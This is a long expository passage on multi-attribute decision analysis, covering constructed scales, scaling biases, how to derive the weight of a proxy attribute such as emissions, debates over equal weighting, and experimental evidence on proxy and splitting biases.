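A scale can also lack a level for something that could happen. The noise scale works for a freight depot that is busy at night, but not for a quarry that blasts all day and is silent after six. People near the quarry sleep with their windows open, so they would be at level 4, along with people who only have to turn up the television. Scorers usually reveal a missing level by asking for a "three and a half" or by choosing a level and adding a note explaining why it does not quite fit.

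The ecologists' scale has gaps of this kind, since the wetland losses it describes jump from 15 per cent to 50 and then to 90. Keeney and Nair allowed for impacts that fell between two levels, and asked their experts for the probability of each interval. The scale's overlap is harder to deal with. A 15 per cent loss of wetlands appears in the descriptions of levels 3, 4 and 5, so two careful ecologists could give the same site different levels.

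Levels can even be in the wrong order. *Investigating level descriptors and their impact on validity* (Grocott, Moe and Verhelst, 2024) examines how well the written descriptions of skill levels in Norway's national English tests indicate the difficulty of the questions. The council could check the order of its levels by asking residents to sort its five descriptions from worst to best without seeing the numbers.

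### Habits that distort the scores

People can misuse a well-written scale. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list five response habits as scaling biases. One is centring, in which people spread their answers evenly around the middle. An officer who scores ten layouts might put the typical one at level 3 even though all ten are quiet. In equal frequency bias, people use every part of the scale about equally often, so the officer would put two of the ten layouts at each level. In range equalising, people use most of the scale whether the options differ a lot or hardly at all.

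The other two habits affect the size of the differences. With contraction bias, people underestimate large differences and overestimate small ones. Logarithmic bias can appear when people choose their own numbers. They may go up by ones to ten, then by tens to a hundred, so the steps grow as the numbers gain digits.

The evidence for these habits comes from studies of physical and social measurement. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt know of no research on how the choice of attribute affects people's judgements in a decision analysis, so it is hard to say how much damage the habits do there. Concrete descriptions should limit the damage. An officer who wants to put a quiet layout at level 3 has to claim that people will need to shut their windows to sleep, which a colleague can check.

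The same habits can distort the values of the levels. Someone who has to give five numbers between 0 and 1 may space them evenly just because it looks tidy. Comparing one improvement with another, as the council did, makes this less likely. People may also react differently to "sleeps through on five nights" and "wakes on two nights", though the two mean the same. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise analysts to consider whether an attribute is framed positively or negatively.

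### Are constructed scales too subjective?

People often object that constructed scales are just somebody's opinion. Keeney and Nair themselves called the ecologists' scale "subjective" and contrasted it with "objective" scales such as dollars.

Weiner and Quiggle tested the objection in *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*. They started from the US Department of Energy's *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Sites Nominated for Characterization* (1986), which compared five possible sites for storing nuclear waste. Experts from the department and its contractors had written scales for the effects on scenery, wildlife, historic places and local communities. Weiner and Quiggle asked professors in the relevant fields to write their own. The professors wrote entirely different scales for scenery and historic places, but kept the department's scales for wildlife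 and communities and added to them.

Weiner and Quiggle then had fifteen students judge the values and weights. When the sites were ranked on the effects expected before the repository closed, Yucca Mountain in Nevada dropped from first place to third. The new scales do not fully explain the drop, because the students also took a very different view of cost. Weiner and Quiggle also kept the department's ratings of the sites, which they call probably the greatest flaw in their study. Their work is good evidence that experts can write very different scales for the same objective, but it does not show how often this would change a decision.

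Using a proxy does not remove the judgement. If the council used decibels, each member's guess about how many people the noise would wake would be hidden in the weight. With the constructed scale, the description of each level and its value are both on paper. A resident who thinks that 0.5 is too generous for a home where people can only sleep with the windows shut can propose 0.3, and the council can check whether the high wall still comes first. (It does, because the wall is at level 4 and no layout is at level 3.)

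Keeney and Nair included a population factor among the scales they called objective. It counts the people living around a site and gives more weight to those who live closer. Anyone can calculate it from a map and census data. A factor of 0.1 is equivalent to 100 people per square mile within 50 miles of the plant. But the factor does not estimate how many of these people radiation would harm, so whoever sets the attribute's weight has to guess that number.

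A written judgement can still be wrong, and a small group of experts may all overlook the same thing. It therefore matters who writes the levels and who values them, as it does for the rubrics developers use to grade AI systems' answers. Weiner and Quiggle recommend that a representative group of citizens or stakeholders help set the values where the public has a say in a decision. A council could also ask officers and residents to draft separate noise scales and then discuss the differences. If the residents' draft included noise in the garden, the council would have to decide whether its objective should cover that too.

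## Working out the weight a proxy deserves

An agency that has to use a proxy can still weight it correctly if someone estimates how the proxy relates to the objective. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) splits an environmental decision into two models. The impact model uses each option's emissions and weather patterns to predict concentrations in the air, and may also predict illness. The preference model assigns values to these results. The weight a minister gives emissions combines a prediction of their effects with a judgment about how much those effects matter, so an analyst has to separate the two to work out the right weight.

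### The derivation

Suppose a regulator's utility depends on the cost of a rule and the illness that remains under it:

U = k_c u_c(cost) + k_h u_h(illness), with k_c + k_h = 1

Each u runs from 0 to 1, and each k is a weight. The regulator knows an option's cost and its emissions, e, but not how much illness will follow. For any level of emissions, an epidemiologist can list the possible numbers of cases and their probabilities. The regulator can then average the utility of illness over those possibilities. Call this average g(e). Since the regulator wants the highest expected utility, g(e) takes the place of u_h:

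expected U = k_c u_c(cost) + k_h g(e)

This step assumes that once the regulator knows an option's emissions, its cost gives no further information about illness.

Emissions need a score that runs from 0 to 1, but g(e) usually covers only part of that distance. Let g(worst) be its value at the highest emissions in the decision and g(best) its value at the lowest. The score is

s(e) = (g(e) − g(worst)) / (g(best) − g(worst))

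Substituting this into the expected utility gives

expected U = k_c u_c(cost) + k_h (g(best) − g(worst)) s(e) + k_h g(worst)

The last term is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the choice. The number in front of s(e) is the proxy's weight before normalisation:

w_e = k_h × (g(best) − g(worst))

If the illness scale spans every outcome that could happen, g(e) stays between 0 and 1, so w_e cannot exceed k_h. The two are equal only if the highest emissions are certain to bring the worst level of illness on the scale and the lowest are certain to bring the best. Otherwise, moving emissions from worst to best covers only part of the range of illness, so w_e is smaller than k_h. This is consistent with the rule that weights grow with ranges, which *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also states.

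The regulator has to average the utilities of the possible outcomes, which can give a different result from taking the utility of the average outcome. Keeney compares a certain loss of half the fish in a stream with an even chance of losing all or none. The average loss is the same, but most people would prefer the certain loss. Similarly, two levels of emissions with the same expected number of cases can deserve different scores if one carries a risk of a very bad year.

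### The emissions example

Suppose the weight on illness, k_h, is 0.6 and the weight on cost, k_c, is 0.4. Costs range over £20 million, the illness scale runs from 1,000 cases to none, and value is linear in both. Preventing all 1,000 cases is therefore worth 1.5 times £20 million, which is £30 million, or £30,000 a case. Emissions range from 500 tonnes to zero. Epidemiologists expect 700 cases at 500 tonnes and 300 at zero, because other sources of pollution would still make people ill. Cutting emissions from 500 tonnes to zero therefore raises the expected utility of illness only from 0.3 to 0.7.

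The weight of emissions is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 before normalisation. Dividing this and the 0.4 weight of cost by their total, 0.64, gives 0.375 for emissions and 0.625 for cost. A regulator who gives emissions the 0.6 that belongs to illness is acting as if cutting 500 tonnes would prevent all 1,000 cases. This error is in the direction that Fischer and colleagues found.

Suppose a measure would cut emissions from 500 tonnes to 250 and cost £8 million. It would raise the emissions score by 0.5 and lower the cost score by 0.4.

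| Weights | Emissions | Cost | Gain from lower emissions | Loss from higher cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from illness | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.160 | +0.140 |
| Derived from the link | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.188 | 0.250 | −0.063 |

Calculating in money confirms the second row. The measure costs £8 million and prevents 200 cases, which this regulator values at £6 million. Under the copied weights, the same cases would be worth £15 million, or £75,000 each.

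The result does not depend on where the regulator puts the ends of the illness scale, as long as k_h changes with them. On a scale from 700 cases to 300, the range of illness is worth £12 million, so the weights are in the ratio 12 to 20, which gives 0.375 and 0.625 directly. On a scale from 600 cases to 400, k_h is only about 0.23. The utility of 700 cases is then −0.5 and that of 300 cases is 1.5, so the difference is 2 and w_e is 0.46, twice k_h. Normalising the weights brings w_e back to 0.375. The proxy's weight can exceed k_h here because the scale leaves out some possible outcomes.

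### Links that are less simple

Keeney describes a study by Gros of sites for nuclear plants on the New England coast. People familiar with four interested groups, including environmentalists and the power companies, stated preferences over cost, the population within fifteen miles, the temperature of the cooling water after its release, and the capacity of the site. Keeney calls all four attributes proxies, though cost in money is usually a natural attribute. Water temperature and population show two ways the link can be less simple than in the emissions example.

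Fish may tolerate slightly warmer water but die once it passes some temperature, and the pollutant could have a similar threshold. Suppose illness falls only once emissions drop below 250 tonnes, so the last 250 tonnes account for all 400 preventable cases. The weight of emissions is still 0.24 before normalisation, because illness at the two ends of the range has not changed. But the £8 million measure now prevents no illness, so the score at 250 tonnes is 0 instead of 0.5. If emissions were already at 250 tonnes, spending £8 million to remove the rest would prevent 400 cases worth £12 million. An analyst who scores tonnes on a straight line would value each cut at £6 million and reject both.

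A threshold also makes the weight depend heavily on the range. If every option emits between 250 and 500 tonnes, emissions deserve no weight, however much the regulator cares about illness.

A proxy can serve more than one objective. The population near a plant, for example, suggests how many people an accident could harm, and perhaps also how many local people would find work there. The analyst works out the proxy's contribution to each objective in the same way and adds them up. A contribution is negative if the objective gets worse as the proxy improves. For example, a remote site has fewer people nearby, but it might also provide fewer local jobs.

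Suppose the pollutant damages forests as well as health. The regulator values the whole range of forest damage at £10 million, and cutting emissions from 500 tonnes to zero would cover 80 per cent of that range. The range of emissions is then worth £12 million for health and £8 million for forests. The total of £20 million equals the range of cost, so emissions and cost each get a weight of 0.5. The measure that halves emissions is now worth £10 million and should go ahead. An observer who knew only about the illness would think the regulator was giving emissions too much weight. A large weight on a proxy is a mistake only if nothing else the decision maker cares about justifies it.

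Several proxies may also indicate the same objective. Suppose the regulator adds a second attribute, the concentration of the pollutant at a monitor in the city, which always rises and falls with emissions. Either attribute alone would deserve a weight of 0.24 before normalisation. Giving 0.24 to each counts the same 400 cases twice and changes the measure's net value, before normalisation, from −0.04 to +0.08. The correct total weight is k_h times the change in expected utility when both proxies go from worst to best together. That total is still 0.24 here, and the regulator can divide it between the two in any proportion. If the monitor also picked up something that the emissions figures miss, the total could be somewhat higher.

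With many proxies and objectives, these contributions are hard to track without writing them down. In the simulations in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, predicting the objectives first produced less error than weighting the attributes directly, unless there were only a few attributes and objectives.

The derivation fails if the link between tonnes and illness differs between options. At £30,000 a case, the earlier rule for remote plants is worth about £670 a tonne, and the rule for plants upwind of a city is worth £4,500 a tonne. The analyst can treat "tonnes upwind of the city" and "tonnes elsewhere" as separate attributes with their own weights, or estimate the illness for each option.

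The additive model may also be wrong. Keeney gives a multiplicative model for cases where the attributes interact. The regulator can still replace u_h with g(e) in that model, but emissions then have no single weight, because the value of reducing them changes with the cost.

### When a wrong weight changes the choice

The measure that halves emissions breaks even when the weight of emissions is 4/9, or about 0.44. A regulator who mistakenly used 0.43 instead of 0.375 would still make the right decision. In the 1970s, psychologists and decision analysts argued about how often errors in weights are this harmless.

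In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reviews studies that predict an outcome from several measurements. In one, 80 graduate students used ten measurements to predict the first-year grades of 90 others. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Adding up the measurements with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. The best possible weights for those data gave 0.69, but weights estimated by regression gave only 0.57 when researchers tested them on new cases. Equal weights make sense only if the measurements are on a common scale, since otherwise the one with the biggest numbers dominates.

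Equal weights do well because different weighted sums of the same measurements tend to agree. If X and Y have the same spread and are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the weights are reversed. Dawes adds that this agreement seems to hold as long as the measurements are not negatively correlated. *Why are we weighting*, a pilot study of four health questionnaires, similarly found that scores with elaborate weights agreed across the questionnaires no better than scores that weighted every item equally.

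McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, had already replied to earlier versions of this argument. McClelland accepts that, with two attributes that are not negatively correlated, scores from equal weights always correlate at least 0.71 with scores from the true weights. But a decision maker needs the best option, and can start by discarding every dominated option, meaning one for which another option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Among those left, a gain on one attribute means a loss on another, so the attributes tend to be negatively correlated.

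*Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) gives an example with eight imaginary cars that have random scores on four attributes. Across all eight cars, every correlation between attributes is positive. Discarding the four dominated cars lowers the correlation between the second and third attributes from 0.06 to −0.89. If the buyer's true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, a buyer who uses equal weights will choose a car worth 17.3 per cent less to them than the best one. Yet the remaining cars' total scores under equal weights and under the true weights have a correlation of 0.90, so a high correlation does not guarantee a good choice.

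The same thing happened with real cars. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, reanalysed the Automobile Club of Southern California's scores for 24 models on eleven attributes. Fuel economy was negatively correlated with acceleration, quietness and crash safety. With the club's own weights, a Volvo came first with 68 points and a BMW tied for eighth with 59. With equal weights, the BMW came first, so a buyer who used them would choose a car that scored 13 per cent lower than the Volvo on the club's weights.

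How much a wrong weight costs depends on how sharply the attributes conflict. McClelland represents the undominated options as points on the curve xᵃ + yᵃ = 1, where x and y are the scores on two attributes. When a is large, some options do well on both. When a is close to 1, any gain on one attribute costs almost as much on the other. Applying these curves to the emissions example shows what happens if the regulator copies the weight of 0.6 instead of using 0.375:

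| Conflict between cost and emissions | Equal scores possible on both | Best option (cost score, emissions score) | Option the copied weights choose | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (a = 8) | 0.92 | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.89, 0.94 | £0.4m |
| Moderate (a = 2) | 0.71 | 0.86, 0.51 | 0.55, 0.83 | £2.2m |
| Sharp (a = 1.1) | 0.53 | 1.00, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.99 | £7.8m |

McClelland thinks moderate conflict is probably the most common in practice. Even then, rough weights are usually good enough if they are in the right order. If the true weight of an attribute is 0.25 and a is 2, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 gives at least 95 per cent of the possible utility. Equal weights give 90 per cent, and swapping the two weights gives only 60 per cent. Stillwell and Edwards report a simulation by David Seaver with a similar result. Among 100 undominated options, rough weights in the correct order gave scores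 that correlated 0.96 with the true ones, compared with 0.51 for equal weights.

Emissions should have less weight than cost, but copying the weight from illness to emissions gives them more. Rules that cut emissions further also tend to cost more, so the regulator cannot rely on the attributes being positively correlated. The studies Dawes reviews are closer to a different problem, in which several proxies indicate one outcome, as test scores and grades both indicate success at university. How an analyst divides weight among such proxies may matter little, but their combined weight relative to cost can decide the choice.

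Dawes and McClelland both discuss the Denver police department's choice of a handgun bullet. The city wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker but was unlikely to kill. Policy makers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet they found was better than the old one at stopping people and less likely to injure them, so it was an improvement whatever the weights. But McClelland shows that it was not the best choice for everyone. On the two main attributes, only three of the 80 bullets could be the best under any weights. The bullet chosen with equal weights was the best for anyone whose weight on stopping power was between 0.33 and 0.54, but it provided only 65 per cent of the available utility for someone with a weight of 0.7.

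McClelland recommends running this kind of check on any shortlist. The analyst discards the dominated options, finds the best option under each plausible set of weights, and calculates how much utility is lost if a different set turns out to be right. In the emissions example, the epidemiologists might estimate that cutting 500 tonnes would prevent 250 to 500 cases, which would put the correct weight of emissions between 0.27 and 0.43. The measure needs a weight of at least 0.44 to be worth its cost, so the regulator can reject it without asking for a better estimate.

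## The 1987 experiment on proxy attributes

Calculating the right weight for a proxy takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but people usually do it in their heads. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Keeney and Raiffa argued that stating preferences over a proxy requires complex inferences, which may exceed people's capacity for consistent judgement and so bias their answers. In 1987, Fischer and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment on pollution control.

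The difficulty alone does not explain why nearly all the subjects erred in the same direction, since someone unsure how much illness a tonne of pollutant causes could guess too high or too low.

### Two sets of answers from each person

Fischer and colleagues asked each subject to assess two sets of pollution control outcomes. Outcomes in one set consisted of a cost and an amount of pollution-related illness, while those in the other consisted of a cost and a level of emissions, the proxy for illness. Because both sets included cost, the researchers could compare what each person would pay to reduce illness with what they would pay to reduce emissions.

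The comparison used expected utility theory as its standard, so the correct weight for emissions depends on each subject's own answers about illness. In the earlier example, where cutting emissions from 500 tonnes to zero prevents an expected 400 cases out of a possible 1,000, someone who gives illness a weight of 0.6 should give emissions 0.375. Someone who gives illness 0.71 should give emissions 0.5, so if both give emissions 0.5, only the first has overweighted the proxy.

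Fischer and colleagues report a large and "near universal" bias towards overweighting emissions, and say it caused a substantial loss of expected utility in a simulated policy decision. Their abstract gives no figure for the bias or the loss, so "large" could mean 50% too much weight or several times too much. It also leaves out how many subjects there were, who they were, and what they were told about the link.

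One way to measure such a loss is to let the weights from a person's answers about emissions pick a policy, then use the same person's answers about illness to value it. Suppose a regulator who values preventing a case at £30,000 has four policies to choose from:

| Emissions cut | Cost | Cases prevented | Net value, correct weight (0.375) | Net value, weight copied from illness (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
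| 150 tonnes | £2m | 120 | £1.6m | £7m |
| 300 tonnes | £7m | 240 | £0.2m | £11m |
| 400 tonnes | £12m | 320 | −£2.4m | £12m |
| 500 tonnes | £20m | 400 | −£8m | £10m |

The regulator cuts 150 tonnes with the correct weight but 400 tonnes with the copied weight, which leaves them £4 million worse off by their own values. The loss depends on the available policies as well as on the bias. If the regulator could only cut 150 tonnes or do nothing, both weights would lead to the same choice and the bias would cause no loss. If the choice were between 150 and 500 tonnes, the loss would be £9.6 million. The loss in the 1987 simulation also depends partly on the policies the researchers included.

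### Three possible shortcuts

Fischer and colleagues modeled three shortcuts that people might use instead of working through the inferences. They called these shortcuts best guess, worst case and relative importance.

They describe relative importance as setting weights from general attitudes about which objectives matter more, instead of from clear preferences about how much of one attribute to give up for another. A subject who feels that health is more important than money gives emissions a high weight because emissions have to do with health. The abstract does not define best guess or worst case, but judging by their names, a person using best guess would treat each level of emissions as if it were certain to cause the most likely amount of illness, and a person using worst case would assume the most illness it could plausibly cause.

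In the example, suppose that emissions of 500 tonnes could lead to anywhere from 400 to 1,000 cases, and zero emissions to anywhere from 200 to 400. The averages are still 700 and 300, and suppose that these are also the most likely figures. If relative importance means copying the weight from illness, the regulator's choice among the four policies would be:

| Method | Cases that cutting 500 tonnes is assumed to prevent | Weight of emissions | Emissions cut | Loss |
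|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 400 | 0.375 | 150 tonnes | none |
| Best guess | 400 | 0.375 | 150 tonnes | none |
| Worst case | 600 | 0.47 | 300 tonnes | £1.4m |
| Relative importance | not considered | 0.6 | 400 tonnes | £4m |

Best guess causes no error here, because value is linear and the most likely figure equals the average. It can also give a proxy too little weight. Suppose that 500 tonnes of emissions leads to 650 cases in six years out of seven and 1,000 in the seventh. The average is still 700, but a regulator who plans for 650 thinks that cutting emissions to zero would prevent only 350 cases, and gives emissions a weight of 0.34.

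Judging by the worst case leads to overweighting the proxy when high emissions make the outcome more uncertain, as they do in the example. If the uncertainty were the same at low and high emissions, the worst outcomes would be as far apart as the average ones, and the weight would be right.

In the example, everyone who copies the weight from illness acts as if a case were worth two and a half times what they believe, whatever value they put on it. Under the worst-case model, the factor is one and a half. Researchers can test which model comes closest by comparing these predictions with each subject's actual weights. Fischer and colleagues report that their results strongly favoured the relative-importance model.

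If people do set weights this way, the bias should get worse as the link gets weaker. If cutting 500 tonnes would prevent only 100 cases, the correct weight of emissions would fall to 0.13, but a person who copies the weight from illness would still give them 0.6. The size of the bias in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to its size for a proxy with a different link. Giving people better information about the link might not help much either, because they may not use it when they set the weight.

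### Which of the two answers is wrong?

The experiment shows that people's two sets of answers conflict, but it does not by itself show which set they should change. Someone who gives both illness and emissions a weight of 0.6 could become consistent either by lowering the weight on emissions to 0.375 or by raising the weight on illness to 0.79. In the second case, the person's original mistake was to give illness too little weight.

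A good reason to trust the answers about illness more is that illness is what the person cares about, and judging it directly requires no guess about a pollutant's effects. But the relative importance model weakens this argument. If people rely on general attitudes to weight emissions, they may do the same for illness, paying little attention to the number of pounds or cases. The answers about illness would then have the same fault as the answers about emissions that they are supposed to check.

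*Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* describes a related experiment in which people judged air pollution policies by their cost to consumers and the illness and deaths that would result. Their answers were quite reliable and stable over two weeks, and additive models fitted to one session's answers predicted the other session's very accurately. Direct judgements about illness are therefore unlikely to be mostly noise, though people can give the same mistaken answer twice. None of the three attributes was a proxy, so the experiment does not show whether judgements about emissions would be as stable.

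A method from Huber, Ariely and Fischer's *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task* (2002) could help to settle the question. To study how people's expressed preferences change with the way researchers ask for them, they trained people to evaluate outcomes according to someone else's known values, then asked them to express those values through choices, ratings and matching (adjusting one option until it is as good as another). Researchers could similarly train subjects on what a case of illness is worth, tell them how emissions affect illness, and ask them to weight emissions. The researchers would then know the correct weight without inferring it from the subjects' answers.

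### Other reasons to give emissions a high weight

Some subjects may have given emissions extra weight because they also cared about forests or clear views, which would not be a mistake. In the example, those other benefits would have to be worth £18 million to justify a weight of 0.6. An experimenter could rule out this explanation by telling subjects that the pollutant harms nothing except health, or by using a proxy that nobody values for its own sake, such as the result of a blood test.

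Researchers could also test whether people give a measure extra weight because it is a proxy by running the illness scale only from 700 cases to 300, so that illness and emissions deserve the same weight. If subjects still gave emissions more weight, copying could not explain the difference.

### How the 2015 review classifies the bias

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list proxy bias among twelve cognitive biases that are hard to correct. They class it as psychophysically based, meaning that the error arises when people translate what they are shown into a response. This category comes from a scheme by Arkes, which also covers errors from automatic mental associations and from using a poor strategy. According to their review, proxy bias can affect both the choice of attributes and the setting of weights.

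The 1987 explanation is that subjects used their general attitudes as a shortcut instead of working out what a change in emissions was worth. This fits better with an error of strategy. The distinction matters because Montibeller and von Winterfeldt expect analytical models to correct such errors easily.

The review calls a bias hard to correct if it tends to resist logic, training, tools or breaking the task into parts. But an analyst can break the weighting of a proxy into parts by asking an expert about the link between the proxy and the outcome, and asking the decision maker about the value of the outcome. The review treats neglect of base rates (how common something is to begin with) as easy to correct for much the same reason, since an analyst can ask for the base rate separately. Proxy bias may belong on the list of hard-to-correct biases when nobody can estimate the link, which is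 often why people use a proxy.

The review also defines the bias differently from the experiment. In its table, the bias is giving a proxy more weight than the fundamental objective it stands for. Fischer and colleagues compared the weights people gave with the weights derived from expected utility theory. A person who gives illness 0.6 and emissions 0.5 has overweighted emissions by the 1987 standard, because the correct weight is 0.375, but does not fit the table's description. Neither does someone who gives both 0.6. The two definitions agree only if illness and emissions have matching ranges.

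### Thirty-nine years without a replication

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite only the 1987 experiment as evidence for proxy bias. They also say they know of no research on the choice of attribute, which is hard to reconcile with citing an experiment that compared a direct attribute with a proxy. Still, the remark shows how little other work they found.

Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, likewise cite no other experiment on proxies. By contrast, five of the fifteen studies they identified examined splitting bias, in which dividing an objective into parts increases its total weight, and all five found a difference. They note that most research on biases in this field dates from 15 to 30 years earlier and usually involved students making hypothetical decisions.

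Marttunen and colleagues then looked for such biases in 61 real analyses of environmental and energy decisions. Their findings mostly agreed with the earlier experiments, but they found no evidence that people give all objectives similar weights, another of the twelve biases in the 2015 table. A bias found in the laboratory may therefore be weak or absent in practice. Marttunen and colleagues did not test for proxy bias, although they say environmental analyses often use proxies.

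As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 1987 experiment. Recent research has studied related biases instead. In *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun (2026) reports four studies of how anchoring (staying too close to a starting number), framing, loss aversion and the preference for keeping things as they are affect the scores and weights in additive models. The studies don't cover proxies. Sun notes that evidence on how biases affect these procedures is still limited.

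A replication should measure choices as well as weights, because a bias in the weights may not affect the choice. Sun found that a preference for the existing option affected the weights people gave, but that the structured procedure greatly reduced its effect on the final decision. The 1987 simulation suggests that proxy bias does affect the choice, and a replication could test whether this also happens with other sets of policies.

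The result may also depend on how an analyst asks for weights. Marttunen and colleagues report that studies disagree on how closely the weights from swing weighting, direct ratings and trade-off questions match. They add that weights can reflect general attitudes when a method does not account for the ranges, which is close to the explanation Fischer and colleagues favoured. Proxy bias could therefore be smaller with a method that makes people compare specific changes, but the 1987 study does not settle this.

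It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond pollution. Most people already think of emissions as harmful, so they may readily give them a high weight. They might be less likely to overweight the number of months needed to process a planning application, which few people care about in itself. Experience could also matter. Marttunen and colleagues mention a study by Huberman and Jiang in which people with more expertise were less likely to divide resources equally. An epidemiologist who works with emissions data might similarly rely less on general attitudes when weighting emissions, but nobody appears to have tested this.

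The simulations in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* address the same problem but do not replicate the experiment, because they had no human subjects. MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros (2007) come closer with their research on consumer products. *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes* studies "crux" attributes, which are important but hard for people to assess, and "sentinel" attributes, which are easy to assess and which people associate with a crux attribute. It argues that people construct product preferences as needed. A sentinel attribute works much like a proxy, but buyers may associate it with a crux attribute even when the two are not actually linked.

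## Other evidence that measurable attributes draw weight

Several other lines of research have found that people give extra weight to attributes that are easy to see, count or compare. Only some of these studies involve proxies, so not all of them are evidence of proxy bias. The work of MacDonald and colleagues on sentinel attributes is the most closely related to proxy bias.

### Quilting as a sign of absorbency

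Buyers want absorbent paper towels but cannot test absorbency in a shop. They can see whether a towel is quilted, and manufacturers advertise quilting as a sign of absorbency. MacDonald and colleagues ran three versions of an online survey, each with about 70 people, and asked each person to make ten choices between towels at the same price. One version gave no information about absorbency, softness or strength, another gave every towel two points out of three on each, and the third gave ratings that varied.

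| What people knew about absorbency | Importance of quilting | Share choosing quilted towels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 | 94% |
| Every towel was the same | 0.16 | 79% |
| Towels differed | 0.09 | 72% |

The importance score is 0 if people do not care about quilting and 0.5 if they all choose the same way. The shares are calculated from the survey's estimates for a simulated market containing every possible towel.

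The fall from 0.38 to 0.16 is not a mistake in itself. Someone who doesn't know how absorbent a towel is should give some weight to quilting as a sign of absorbency, and should stop doing so on learning that all the towels absorb equally well. To show proxy bias, the researchers would also need to know how much more absorbent quilted towels are, which they did not measure.

MacDonald and colleagues' best evidence that people overweight proxies is that quilting scored 0.38 when absorbency was hidden, while absorbency scored 0.34 when people could choose it. A proxy should not matter more than what it indicates, unless people also like it for its own sake. But the highest possible score is 0.5 for an attribute with two levels, such as quilting, and 0.67 for one with three, such as absorbency, so the scores are not really comparable. The researchers also did not calculate margins of error.

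They had expected recycled paper to work as a sentinel too, because buyers may associate it with poor quality. Instead, people strongly preferred recycled towels in all three versions. Recycled content may have stood for being kind to the environment, which the survey never mentioned, or people may have given the answer they thought respectable.

### Attributes that happen to be on the list

People can also overrate an attribute just because somebody has mentioned it. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, showed each of 171 students four comments about a touring bicycle. Some students read about its cornering, comfort, frame and paintwork, and the rest about its components, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds, the researchers took the comments away and asked the students which attributes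 matter most in a bicycle. On average, students listed 2.25 of the four attributes they had read about and 1.23 of the four they had not. Among the 18 students who knew most about bicycles, the difference was not significant.

In another experiment, 98 business students read about three good features of a car and then divided 100 per cent among the attributes on a form according to their importance. Students whose form listed those three features and "all other attributes" gave the three a total of 80.8 per cent. When the form listed nine attributes and "all other attributes", the same three got 34.7 per cent. Students with the short form also liked the car more. Their average rating was 1.65 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 0.31 for those with the long form.

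The form itself could explain most of this gap in importance. If people divided the points evenly, three attributes would get 75 per cent on a form with four lines and 30 per cent on a form with ten. Both groups were only about five points above an even split. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weights depend on the list people are given, but weaker evidence that reading about a feature makes it seem more important.

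The bicycle experiment does not have this problem, because the students wrote their own lists. But their error differs from proxy bias. Frame strength is a direct attribute for someone who wants a strong frame, so the students did not have to infer anything from it. They went wrong by neglecting what the comments left out. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that a reminder of other features helped. In their third experiment, students who read about one car overrated the three features in its description, but those who also read about a second car with six other features did not.

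A regulator whose table has a column for emissions but none for illness or scenery could make both errors, misjudging how much illness the emissions cause and forgetting scenery altogether.

### Objectives with more attributes

Dividing points evenly could also explain splitting bias, in which an objective gains weight when an analyst divides it into more attributes. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives that were divided into a total of three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight under several weighting methods. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgements of whole options. The researchers suggest that attributes spelled out in detail are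 more noticeable and come to mind more easily.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes a more specific explanation. People start by giving every attribute in a group the same weight, then adjust towards their real preferences but stop too soon. Suppose a regulator's true weights are 0.6 for cost and 0.4 for illness, and the regulator always stops halfway. With two attributes, the regulator starts at 0.5 each and ends at 0.55 for cost and 0.45 for illness. If the analyst divides illness into asthma and heart disease, each with a true weight of 0.2, the regulator starts at one third each and ends at 0.47 for cost and 0.27 for each disease. Illness now has 0.53 in total and outweighs cost.

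The paper tested this explanation on employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes twice, once with the attributes grouped under objectives and once without. The two sets of weights differed in a way that was consistent with the explanation.

In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object that earlier studies drew conclusions about individuals from the average weights of large groups. An average can rise because everyone shifts a little or because a few people shift a lot. They add that averages tend towards even weights. If half a group gives cost 0.8 and illness 0.2 and the other half does the reverse, the average is 0.5 each, although nobody thinks the two are equal. The objection is weaker against the utility study, which had two sets of weights from each person.

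They also show that weights based only on the rank order of the attributes can easily produce a bias. If cost ranks first and illness second, one common formula gives cost 0.75 and illness 0.25. If the analyst then splits illness into two diseases, the formula gives cost 0.61 and the diseases 0.28 and 0.11, so the total weight on illness rises to 0.39 even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

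Splitting bias affects direct attributes as well as proxies, so it is a separate error from overweighting proxies. In practice, though, it probably favours objectives that are easy to measure, because they tend to be split into more attributes. An agency that monitors four pollutants can easily end up with four attributes for air quality and one for scenery.

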